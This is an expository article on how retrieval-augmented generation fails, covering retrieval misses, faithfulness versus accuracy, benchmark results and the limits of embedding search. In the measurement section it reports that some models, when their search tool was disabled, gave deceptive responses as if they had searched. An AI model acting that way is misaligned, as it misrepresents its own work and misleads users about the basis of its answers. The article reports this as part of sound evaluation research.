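# Failure modes of retrieval grounding in language models

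## How retrieval grounding works and what is claimed for it

Retrieval grounding means giving a language model documents from a search and having it answer from them. Without documents, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. This knowledge is called parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric memory has gaps, stops at some date, and contains nothing from a company's private files. Retrieval grounding makes up for this by adding text to the model's context, the text available to it when it answers. The standard technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave it that name. Customer support chatbots, legal assistants and web search tools now use it.

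### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an analyst has a large collection of company filings and asks, "What was the revenue growth for ACME Corp in Q2 2023?" The collection contains the sentence that answers the question: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." This example comes from Anthropic's 2024 developer guide, *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. For collections under 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages, Anthropic advised skipping the search and putting everything into the prompt, the input that the model receives. A larger collection needs a retriever, the component that searches it and returns passages for a question.

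Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Software first splits every document into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens, and each passage repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before it, so a sentence cut at one boundary usually appears whole in the neighbouring passage. Splitting can also separate a passage from the context it needs, as the ACME sentence shows. Without the rest of the filing, a reader can't tell that "the company" is ACME or when "the previous quarter" was, so the passage contains the answer but almost nothing that connects it with the question.

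An embedding model, itself a neural network, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The default in OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a tool that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, was 256 numbers per passage. When the question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and looks for the stored vectors closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

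$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

where *q* is the question's vector and *d* the passage's. The score depends only on the angle between the two and reaches 1 when they point the same way.

OpenAI illustrates the ranking with the question "When did we go to the moon?" and three candidate sentences. One about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a moon cake scores 28%. A measure of shared words would put the moon cake sentence first and the landing sentence last, at zero, so the vectors do much better here. But the Armstrong sentence comes second even though it contains no date. Cosine similarity measures resemblance, and a passage that closely resembles a question without helping to answer it is called a distractor.

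Word matching is still useful for finding exact strings, such as "Error code TS-999". Anthropic warns that an embedding model may return passages about error codes in general. Anthropic and OpenAI describe systems that run both kinds of search and merge the rankings. They also add a reranker, a further model that scores each candidate passage against the question. In Anthropic's tests, the reranker scored 150 candidates and kept 20.

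The system then places the best *k* passages in the prompt with the question. Developers choose *k* by trial. Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10 passages, while Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and got the best results with 20.

Then the model generates the answer. Lewis and colleagues had it process each passage separately and added up the results. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

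$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for passage *z*, which grows with the passage's similarity to the question. The product is the probability that the model generates the answer, token by token, given the question and that one passage. An answer scores well if highly ranked passages make it likely. Systems of the kind Anthropic describes drop the sum and put all *k* passages into a single prompt. In either design, the passages only shift the probabilities of the next token. Nothing confines the model to the retrieved text, and its parametric memory still contributes. Lewis and colleagues observed this mixture of retrieval and memory when their model generated a quiz clue about Hemingway. One retrieved passage had most of the weight at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but after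 the first token no passage stood out. The same kind of model without retrieval, given only "The Sun", completed the title from memory.

The last step is citation. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model marks the sentences that support each claim as it generates the answer, and the software turns each mark into a quotation with a page number or character position. The analyst would see "revenue grew by 3%" with a pointer to the sentence in the filing. According to Anthropic, the feature will not cite a document or location outside those supplied, which rules out invented sources, but the cited sentence may still not support the claim. Citations can also be missing, so Anthropic tells developers who extract values from a document to check that each value has one.

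Retrieval from the open web follows the same basic steps, except that the model also decides whether to search and writes the queries, as with Google's search tool for its Gemini models. A model that then uses the results to decide whether to search again is a search agent.

### Why retrieval should reduce errors

Lewis and colleagues started from three problems with parametric memory, the knowledge stored in a model's weights. It is hard to revise, it is hard to inspect, and models that depend on it produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Retrieval was meant to ease all three problems. Taking a figure from a page in the context should be easier than recalling it from training, an editor can correct the page without retraining the model, and a reader can look the page up.

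In early tests, the RAG system gave the expected answer to 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions. The best closed-book system in the comparison, which answered from parametric memory alone, scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG generator had only 400 million. Human evaluators also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue from the RAG system and one from BART, the same generator without retrieval. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, the BART clue more factual in 7.1%, and both poor in 17.7%.

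Lewis and colleagues' most telling experiment concerned 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia as its collection, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the copies swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 ones. This supports their claim that one can update such a system by replacing its documents. But the answers were only about as current as the collection, and even with the right collection roughly three in ten were wrong. They also warned that no external source is likely ever to be entirely factual.

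A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. Researchers from their own lab rated responses on topics absent from the training conversations and marked any that contained a factual error. Retrieval cut the share of responses with errors from 68.2% to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. A drop that large is hard to dismiss, but it is unclear how much of it carries over to current models, because the comparison was with a small model that knew little, and a model with better parametric memory has less to gain from retrieval.

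Shuster and colleagues also found that retrieving more documents could increase hallucination. When they raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 25, the hallucination rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5% in one design and from 7.9% to 19.8% in their best design. They rated only 100 responses, so the smaller rise could easily be due to chance, though the larger one probably is not.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

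The raters in that study judged accuracy, which is whether an answer is true. Faithfulness is whether an answer matches the retrieved text, and an answer can have either property without the other.

One of the chatbots gave a reply that agreed with its stored text but was false. In a conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, it said he was the current manager of Monaco. He held that job when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made, but had since left.

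*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of machine summaries of BBC articles, gives an example of a summary that is accurate but not faithful to its source. The article reported that a Conservative politician had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary placed the election in 2016, which is the right year, but the article never mentions it. RAG systems can do something similar. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, whether from memory or from clues in the passages.

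Maynez and colleagues think that true statements that go beyond the source document are acceptable, at least in summaries, where background knowledge can improve the text, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Their own data give some reason for caution, since over 90% of the information that models added from outside the article was wrong. Those models date from 2020, and newer ones presumably add fewer falsehoods. But even if a model's memory improves, a reader who wants to verify an added statement has no passage to compare it with. Strictly following the context, on the other hand, produces false answers whenever the context is false. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats the choice between these policies as a trade-off, and proposes a method that weighs the user's request, the retrieved text and parametric memory against one another, so that neither the text nor memory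 takes precedence by default.

### Points of failure and the claims at stake

The system can fail on the ACME question at each stage. The retriever may miss the passage with the 3% figure. It may return that passage among distractors, such as ACME's results for another quarter, and the model may use the wrong one. The model may ignore the passage and answer from parametric memory. The passage may itself be false or come from an unreliable source. Two filings may give different figures, with no indication of which is right. The answer may also misstate what the cited page says.

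Retrieving relevant passages does not guarantee a faithful answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares 113 configurations of RAG systems and finds practically no correlation (r = −0.01) between how well a configuration ranked relevant passages and how faithful its answers were. The paper cautions that the pooled figure may conceal patterns within groups of similar configurations. Still, the result does not support the assumption that better retrieval leads to more faithful answers.

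Against this background one can ask what grounding is supposed to achieve. People make at least three different claims for it, and they are easy to run together:

1. Grounding lowers the average error rate.
2. Grounded answers can be checked.
3. Grounded answers can be relied on without checking.

Google Cloud makes the first two claims when it lists fewer hallucinations and links to sources among the benefits of grounding, and Anthropic offers citations "so you can verify answers". The strongest claim is more often implied than stated. Google Cloud comes close to making it by presenting a connection to "sources of truth" as the way to overcome obstacles to dependable responses.

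The early experiments found that retrieval lowered the average error rate for the models and questions they used. But the average can fall even if bad passages cause the model to get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Someone adding retrieval to a system that already works well would want to know about these new errors separately.

An answer can be checked only if it cites text that bears on the claim and someone opens the citations. Even then, the reader is mainly checking faithfulness, meaning whether the answer matches its source. A reader who traced the statement about Henry to the stored Wikipedia page would have found it confirmed there.

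Relying on answers without checking them requires much more. In Shuster and colleagues' best system, about one response in thirteen still contained something false. That may be tolerable in a chat about football but would not be in a legal brief, and the improvement from 68.2% does not help a reader who cannot tell which responses are wrong. Such a reader needs the error rate for the questions they will actually ask. They also need the system to abstain, or decline to answer, when it lacks sufficient context, meaning retrieved text that contains enough to answer the question.

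## Measuring what retrieval adds and what it breaks

### Four outcomes for each question

To measure the effect of retrieval, a tester can ask a system the same questions with and without it and grade both sets of answers against the same key. Each question then falls into one of four groups: the model was right both times, wrong both times, right only with retrieval, or right only without it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right closed-book and 850 right with retrieval. The questions might divide like this:

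| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 650 | 50 (broken) | 700 |
| Wrong closed-book | 200 (repaired) | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A developer might well report only that accuracy rose by 15 points with retrieval. But of the 700 questions the model could answer without retrieval, it now gets 50 wrong, or one in fourteen.

Someone who knows only the two totals, 700 and 850, can work out that repairs outnumber breaks by 150, but not that retrieval broke 50 answers. The number of broken answers could be anything from 0 to 150, since 150 answers are wrong with retrieval. That upper limit becomes informative when few answers are wrong with retrieval. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without the web, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released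 with the model. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 95.1% with web search and cites it as a sign that the test has become too easy. If both runs used the same questions, search broke at most 4.9% of the answers and repaired at least 40%.

Some changes have nothing to do with retrieval, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. A second closed-book run shows how many answers change by themselves. The usual significance test for paired results, McNemar's test, ignores the questions whose outcome stayed the same and compares the number repaired, *R*, with the number broken, *B*:

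$$\chi^2=\frac{(R-B)^2}{R+B}$$

If retrieval made no difference, a changed answer would be equally likely to be a break or a repair, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. The result in the invented example is 150²/250 = 90.

Sorting answers into right and wrong also hides abstention. In OpenAI's closed-book SimpleQA runs, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined about half the questions. An older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Their accuracy is nearly equal, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many false answers. A tester should therefore count abstentions separately and look for questions that the model declined closed-book but answers wrongly with retrieved text. The four-group table puts these under "wrong both times", although retrieval has left the user worse off.

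The closed-book run also needs care, because a model without its usual search tool may respond as if it had used it. When OpenAI disabled tools such as web browsing or made them return errors, o3 gave deceptive responses in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, in which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Telling the model that it has no search tool makes the comparison fairer than disabling the tool without notice.

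### Browsing on and off in OpenAI's tests

In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 with and without web browsing, using prompts from two public tests. LongFact asks for detailed responses about specific objects or broad concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model graded each response by listing its factual claims and checking them on the web in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. According to the GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-thinking without browsing had an error rate of 1.1% of claims on LongFact's concepts, 1.4% on its objects and 3.7% on FActScore. With browsing, the rates fell to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%.

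These are rates per claim, and a long answer makes many claims. If each of *n* claims has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If errors were independent, an answer with 30 claims would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error at a 1.0% error rate per claim, and a 68% chance at a 3.7% rate. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer answers would be affected. Still, the 1.0% rate understates the risk of being misled for a reader who relies on whole answers. OpenAI also noted, when it introduced GPT-5.2, that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response.

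Ordinary use also produced more errors than the public tests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations with browsing enabled, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. The figures for GPT-4o were 12.9% and 20.6%. A different automated grader produced these figures, and it agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is the developer's own assessment, and a grader that disagrees with humans this often is better suited to comparing models than to measuring one model's exact error rate.

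The production figures also do not measure what browsing contributed, because OpenAI gave no matching figures with browsing off. Since the model decides whether to search, some of these answers may have come from parametric memory alone.

OpenAI announced that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with its predecessor, in a test with search enabled and reasoning effort at its maximum. In the model's system card, which used prompts representative of production conversations, OpenAI described it as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The difference between the two results may come from the settings, which is a reason to ask for them whenever a company quotes an improvement.

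In 2026 OpenAI moved to testing models on harder conversations, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI records whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.5. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

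The newer test cannot replace comparing results with browsing on and off. It compares each model with its predecessor, so a better score may reflect better memory, better searching or more careful writing. It is also much better at detecting fixed errors than new ones, because every conversation contains an earlier failure. It leaves out the questions that older models answered without drawing complaints, which are where a new model or retriever would introduce new errors.

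### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models were close to perfect scores on the older tests. GPT-5 models had error rates of around 1% on LongFact even without browsing, probably because its topics are well documented on the web. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. One coding question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a cluster of computers in sync.

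Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question, then two follow-up questions from a second model playing the user. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. An automated judge then extracts the claims from the answers, searches for each cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim, and it counts a hallucination if either check fails. Checking only that the source exists would have missed one case in which a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA and stated that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

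For coding, the judge instead checks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, and fails the whole response if it finds even one. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the other three domains and sampled up to five claims per response.

They ran two models with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of failed responses in the case of coding:

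| | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking, but the rate rose for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Opus on coding. Each combination of model and subject was tested on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so these rises of two or three points could be chance. Even so, search brought no measurable improvement in either case, and a law firm or software team that looked only at the averages would have expected a large one.

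The averages are far above the 1.0% that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking on biographies, partly because the questions are harder and partly because the measure is different. HalluHard tests whether a citation supports its claim. A closed-book model has to recall citations from memory, and the judge counts even a true statement as a hallucination if the model cites a nonexistent paper for it. So the 60% for Opus without search does not mean that 60% of its claims were false, and the fall to 30% overstates how much search improved accuracy. The figures are more useful as a measure of how often a reader can check a claim against its citation.

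For research questions, Fan and colleagues separated reference failures, where the cited source did not exist or its details were wrong, from content failures, where the source did not support the claim. With search, the share of Opus's claims with a reference failure fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with a content failure fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

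The two categories overlap, since a source that does not exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them. The share of these claims fell by half for Opus, from 45.4% to 22.6%, but barely changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, from 47.2% to 46.2%. Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement on research questions therefore came from fewer bad references. Claims that go beyond a real source may be harder for a reader to notice than an invented title, which a quick search exposes.

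Fan and colleagues suggest that PDFs are one reason for the gap between the models. GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the retrieved links. If that explanation is right, part of Opus's advantage came from citing pages it could read, though a specialist might still prefer that it cite the original paper.

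Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. All ten responses were to research questions, so the judge's reliability on law and medicine is less certain. Judging errors of this size could matter for the smaller differences, but they are much too small to explain a drop of more than 50 points, like Opus's on research questions.

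Reasoning effort and conversation length also affected the results. On legal cases without search, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to high lowered the hallucination rate from 33.5% to 25.7%, a larger change than search made. In the domains that required citations, errors became more common in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. A fair comparison therefore has to hold reasoning effort and conversation length constant. Both models have since been superseded, and Fan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally hallucinated less, so these rates should not be applied to current products.

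### Assigning an error to a stage

HalluHard's totals cannot show how many claims search corrected or made wrong, because the model writes different claims each time. One solution is to decide in advance what a good answer must contain. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a reference answer divided into statements that a correct response must include, for a total of 1,925 statements. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question with and without retrieval, and 18 medical experts marked the results.

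The experts examined each stage in turn. For retrieval, they compared the 16 passages returned for each question with the required statements. Only 22% of the passages supported any required statement. For 31% of the questions, none of the passages did, and together the passages covered about a third of the required statements.

To assess evidence selection, the experts checked which passages the models cited. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages retrieved. On average, it cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer. Llama's citations were about as precise, at 43%, but it cited only 28% of the relevant passages.

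The experts judged the last stage, writing, by whether the response was correct and complete. The share of GPT-4o's responses without any factual error fell from 68.0% closed-book to 62.0% with retrieval, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop is a net loss of only 12 responses out of 200, and the experts' agreement on factual correctness was only moderate (0.51, where 1 is perfect). The result is therefore weak evidence that retrieval did harm, but better evidence that it failed to produce the improvement people expect.

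To connect the stages, Kim and colleagues sorted the required statements by what had happened to the supporting passage, and then measured how many of the statements each model included:

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o closed-book | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama closed-book | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
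| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Omissions in the bottom row start with the retriever, which never gave the model the passage. In the middle row, the model received the passage but did not cite it, so omissions there are failures of selection. In the top row, the model cited the right passage, so omissions there are failures of writing. Retrieval helped only in the top row. In the bottom row, Llama included fewer of the statements than it did from memory alone, so the passages it did receive seem to have displaced some of what it could otherwise recall.

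The comparison between the top and middle rows needs caution. A model is more likely to cite a passage when it has used its content, so the cited group would look better even if citing itself had no effect. The bottom row does not have this problem because retrieval finished before the model began to write.

The same method applies to false statements. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were correct, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the smaller model, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%, so it depended much more on the quality of the retrieved passages.

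Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the first two stages. They trained a filter on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages and searched again using the model's first answer as the query. On five sets of medical exam questions, the combination raised Llama's accuracy over its closed-book score by up to 12.0 points, and the gains were significant on four sets (McNemar's test). GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the other three.

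Ordinary retrieval accounts for most of the largest gain. Llama scored 52.8% closed-book on that set, 62.0% with ordinary retrieval of 32 passages, and 64.8% with the full repair and the same number of passages. On another set, MedQA, the whole gain came from the repair. Llama scored 67.2% closed-book, 66.0% with ordinary retrieval of 16 passages, and 76.2% with the repaired version. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, and a developer would need a separate test to pick the best setting in advance. The repair also requires an extra answer and an extra search for each question, a filtering step, and labels from medical experts to train the filter.

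### When retrieval helps least

GPT-4o gained nothing on the sets where it was already strong. It scored 92.2% closed-book on MedQA, 93.0% on the medical part of MMLU and 86.4% on that of MMLU-Pro, two broad exam collections, and ordinary retrieval lowered all three scores whether it supplied one passage or 32. Simple arithmetic explains why a strong model has more to lose. Let *a* be closed-book accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that retrieval repairs and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

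$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,b$$

and retrieval breaks even when

$$a=\frac{r}{r+b}$$

In the invented example, retrieval repaired 200 of 300 wrong answers and broke 50 of 700 right ones, so *r* is 0.67 and *b* is 0.07. At those rates, retrieval lowers the accuracy of any model that answers more than about 90% of questions correctly closed-book. Both rates vary between models. A stronger model may be misled less often by bad passages, which lowers *b*, but the questions it still gets wrong may have answers that are hard to find, which lowers *r*. The documents also affect *b*, and if someone has tampered with the documents, closed-book answers can be more accurate than grounded ones.

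Without retrieval, language models are usually most accurate on well-known facts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) showed this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, while increasing model size mainly improved recall of popular ones. They proposed retrieving only when a subject was obscure enough to need it, which raised accuracy and reduced computation.

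Results from newer models roughly fit this pattern. Browsing removed 27 errors per thousand claims from gpt-5-thinking's biographies, where its closed-book error rate was highest, but only four per thousand from its answers about LongFact's concepts. In HalluHard, both models gained most from search on research papers and medical guidelines, where they had done worst without it. Coding is a partial exception, since search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failures there even though they were already fairly low. A closed-book run on a sample of the intended questions is therefore an easy way to make a first forecast, because it shows how much retrieval could repair or break. Measuring *r* and *b* still requires a trial with the actual retriever.

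A system could run fewer searches by letting the model search only when it is unsure, but a model's uncertainty is an unreliable signal for obscure facts. Fan and colleagues gave several models 350 short questions, some about invented items, such as papers that do not exist, and others about real but little-known papers and artworks. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess at the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think that models have seen traces of the real items in training, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right. A system that searches only when the model abstains could therefore skip the searches that would help most. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more on obscure items with reasoning turned on, so the signal may become more reliable as models improve.

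Even a mediocre retriever will raise accuracy on questions about a company's private filings, such as the one about ACME's revenue, because a model that has never seen the filings can answer almost none of them correctly on its own. Deciding whether to add web search is harder when the model already answers most of its questions correctly, since retrieval can turn some of those answers wrong. An outside auditor of a commercial product may not be able to turn retrieval off to count these errors, but the team that builds the system can, and it should do so before release.

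## When the search does not return the answer

Retrieval can correct an answer only if the passages contain the needed information. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, the search found no useful passage for 31% of the questions. The model then has text on the right topic in its context but no answer, and it can mislead the user if it fails to detect that the answer is missing.

### Why retrievers miss

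A search that matches words fails when the passage uses different words from the query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, using 46 short descriptions of people and the things they like. They replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and searched again. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, lost more than 89% of its score, while Qwen3, an embedding model, still lost 38.9%.

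A question may also depend on facts from several documents. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question that asks what role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed actresses but not their roles in the series. A page about the series is unlikely to mention the film, so it resembles only the part of the question about the series. The chance of missing a passage also grows with the number of passages needed. If a retriever finds each one 80% of the time, independently, it finds all four passages for a four-step question only 41% of the time.

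A retriever cannot return a page that is missing from the collection. A stale page is harder to notice than a missing one because it matches the question as closely as a current page would. Lewis and colleagues showed how much this can matter in an experiment with an outdated copy of Wikipedia. On the web, a page may also be in a format the model cannot open, as with the PDFs in HalluHard.

### The limit of single-vector search

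Even with perfect wording and a complete collection, a retriever that stores one vector per document cannot return every combination of documents. Suppose each of *n* documents has a vector of length one, made of *d* numbers, and the system returns the *k* documents closest to the query. Weller and colleagues asked how large *d* must be so that, for every possible set of *k* documents, some query puts exactly that set at the top. They required each document in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, and proved that

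$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Every set needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume is proportional to the radius to the power *d*, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d* small ones.

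With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of models in use, six numbers per vector satisfy the bound for retrieving any single document from a million. Retrieving any set of ten requires at least 52 numbers per vector, any set of 100 at least 425, and any set of 1,000 at least 3,296. Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 numbers per vector. The theorem therefore does not prevent a system from finding the one passage about ACME's revenue, but it matters for questions that need a particular combination of many documents.

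These are minimum values, and actual systems need more. Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without any language, in which an optimiser could place the vectors anywhere so that every pair of documents had a query that returned it. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimated that vectors of 512 numbers would fail beyond about 500,000 documents and vectors of 1,024 beyond about 4 million. Their fitted curve puts the limit for 256 numbers, the default in OpenAI's file search, at roughly 66,000. An embedding model has less freedom than the optimiser because its vectors must also represent the meaning of the text.

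The researchers then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 descriptions of people and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. Training an embedding model on similar examples barely helped, so unfamiliar material does not explain the failure. In a version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding model still placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. The optimiser had solved that version with 12 numbers per vector, far fewer than these models use, so the theorem alone cannot explain their scores.

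LIMIT is a deliberately hard test because it pairs documents in almost every possible way. Ordinary questions probably need far fewer combinations, and the theorem doesn't show which ones will fail. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that can tolerate a few mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it read the 46 descriptions directly, so a strong model may be useful as a reranker, but it can only rerank documents that the first search returns. If most of the correct documents are outside the top 100, reordering those 100 cannot recover them. Combining vector search with word matching would help on LIMIT, but it would help less when the question and the document use different words.

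### When the retrieved text is sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient, and so is text that requires specialist knowledge from elsewhere.

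Applying this definition does not require the correct answer, so software can do it while a system is running. But a false or outdated page can count as sufficient, as the old Wikipedia page naming Thierry Henry as Monaco's manager would.

To automate the labelling, Joren and colleagues first had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, matched 88%, and checking whether the expected answer appeared in the text matched 81%. The precision and recall figures imply that Gemini wrongly labelled 4 of the 53 insufficient contexts as sufficient, and FLAMe 10. These counts are small, but this error matters most to someone who wants the system to stop when evidence is missing.

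Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label the contexts in three tests. They took 452 questions from FreshQA, which asks about changing facts and comes with hand-picked web pages, and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which include questions that need facts from several passages. In MuSiQue, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the questions were labelled answerable. Raising the context limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of sufficient contexts, and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

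A separate automated grader sorted the answers into correct, wrong and abstained. Even with sufficient context, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions. Better retrieval would not fix some of these errors, because the model failed to combine facts or do arithmetic, or because the page disagreed with the answer key.

When the context was insufficient, the models both answered wrongly and abstained more often. They still tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions with several steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o but also answered fewer questions correctly. The leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context.

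Some of those correct answers came from parametric memory. Others were lucky guesses, as when the question had a yes-or-no answer or asked which of two bands had more members. Sometimes the retrieved text supplied one missing fact and parametric memory supplied the rest. All of these count as correct in an accuracy test, but a reader could not confirm the answers from the retrieved pages.

### Why partial evidence can be worse than none

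Joren and colleagues compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved text:

| | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Retrieval is partly meant to reduce abstentions, since the retrieved text lets the model answer questions it could not answer before. But Gemini abstained on every question without retrieval, so any wrong answer it gave with retrieval was new. GPT-4o's abstention rate hardly changed, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

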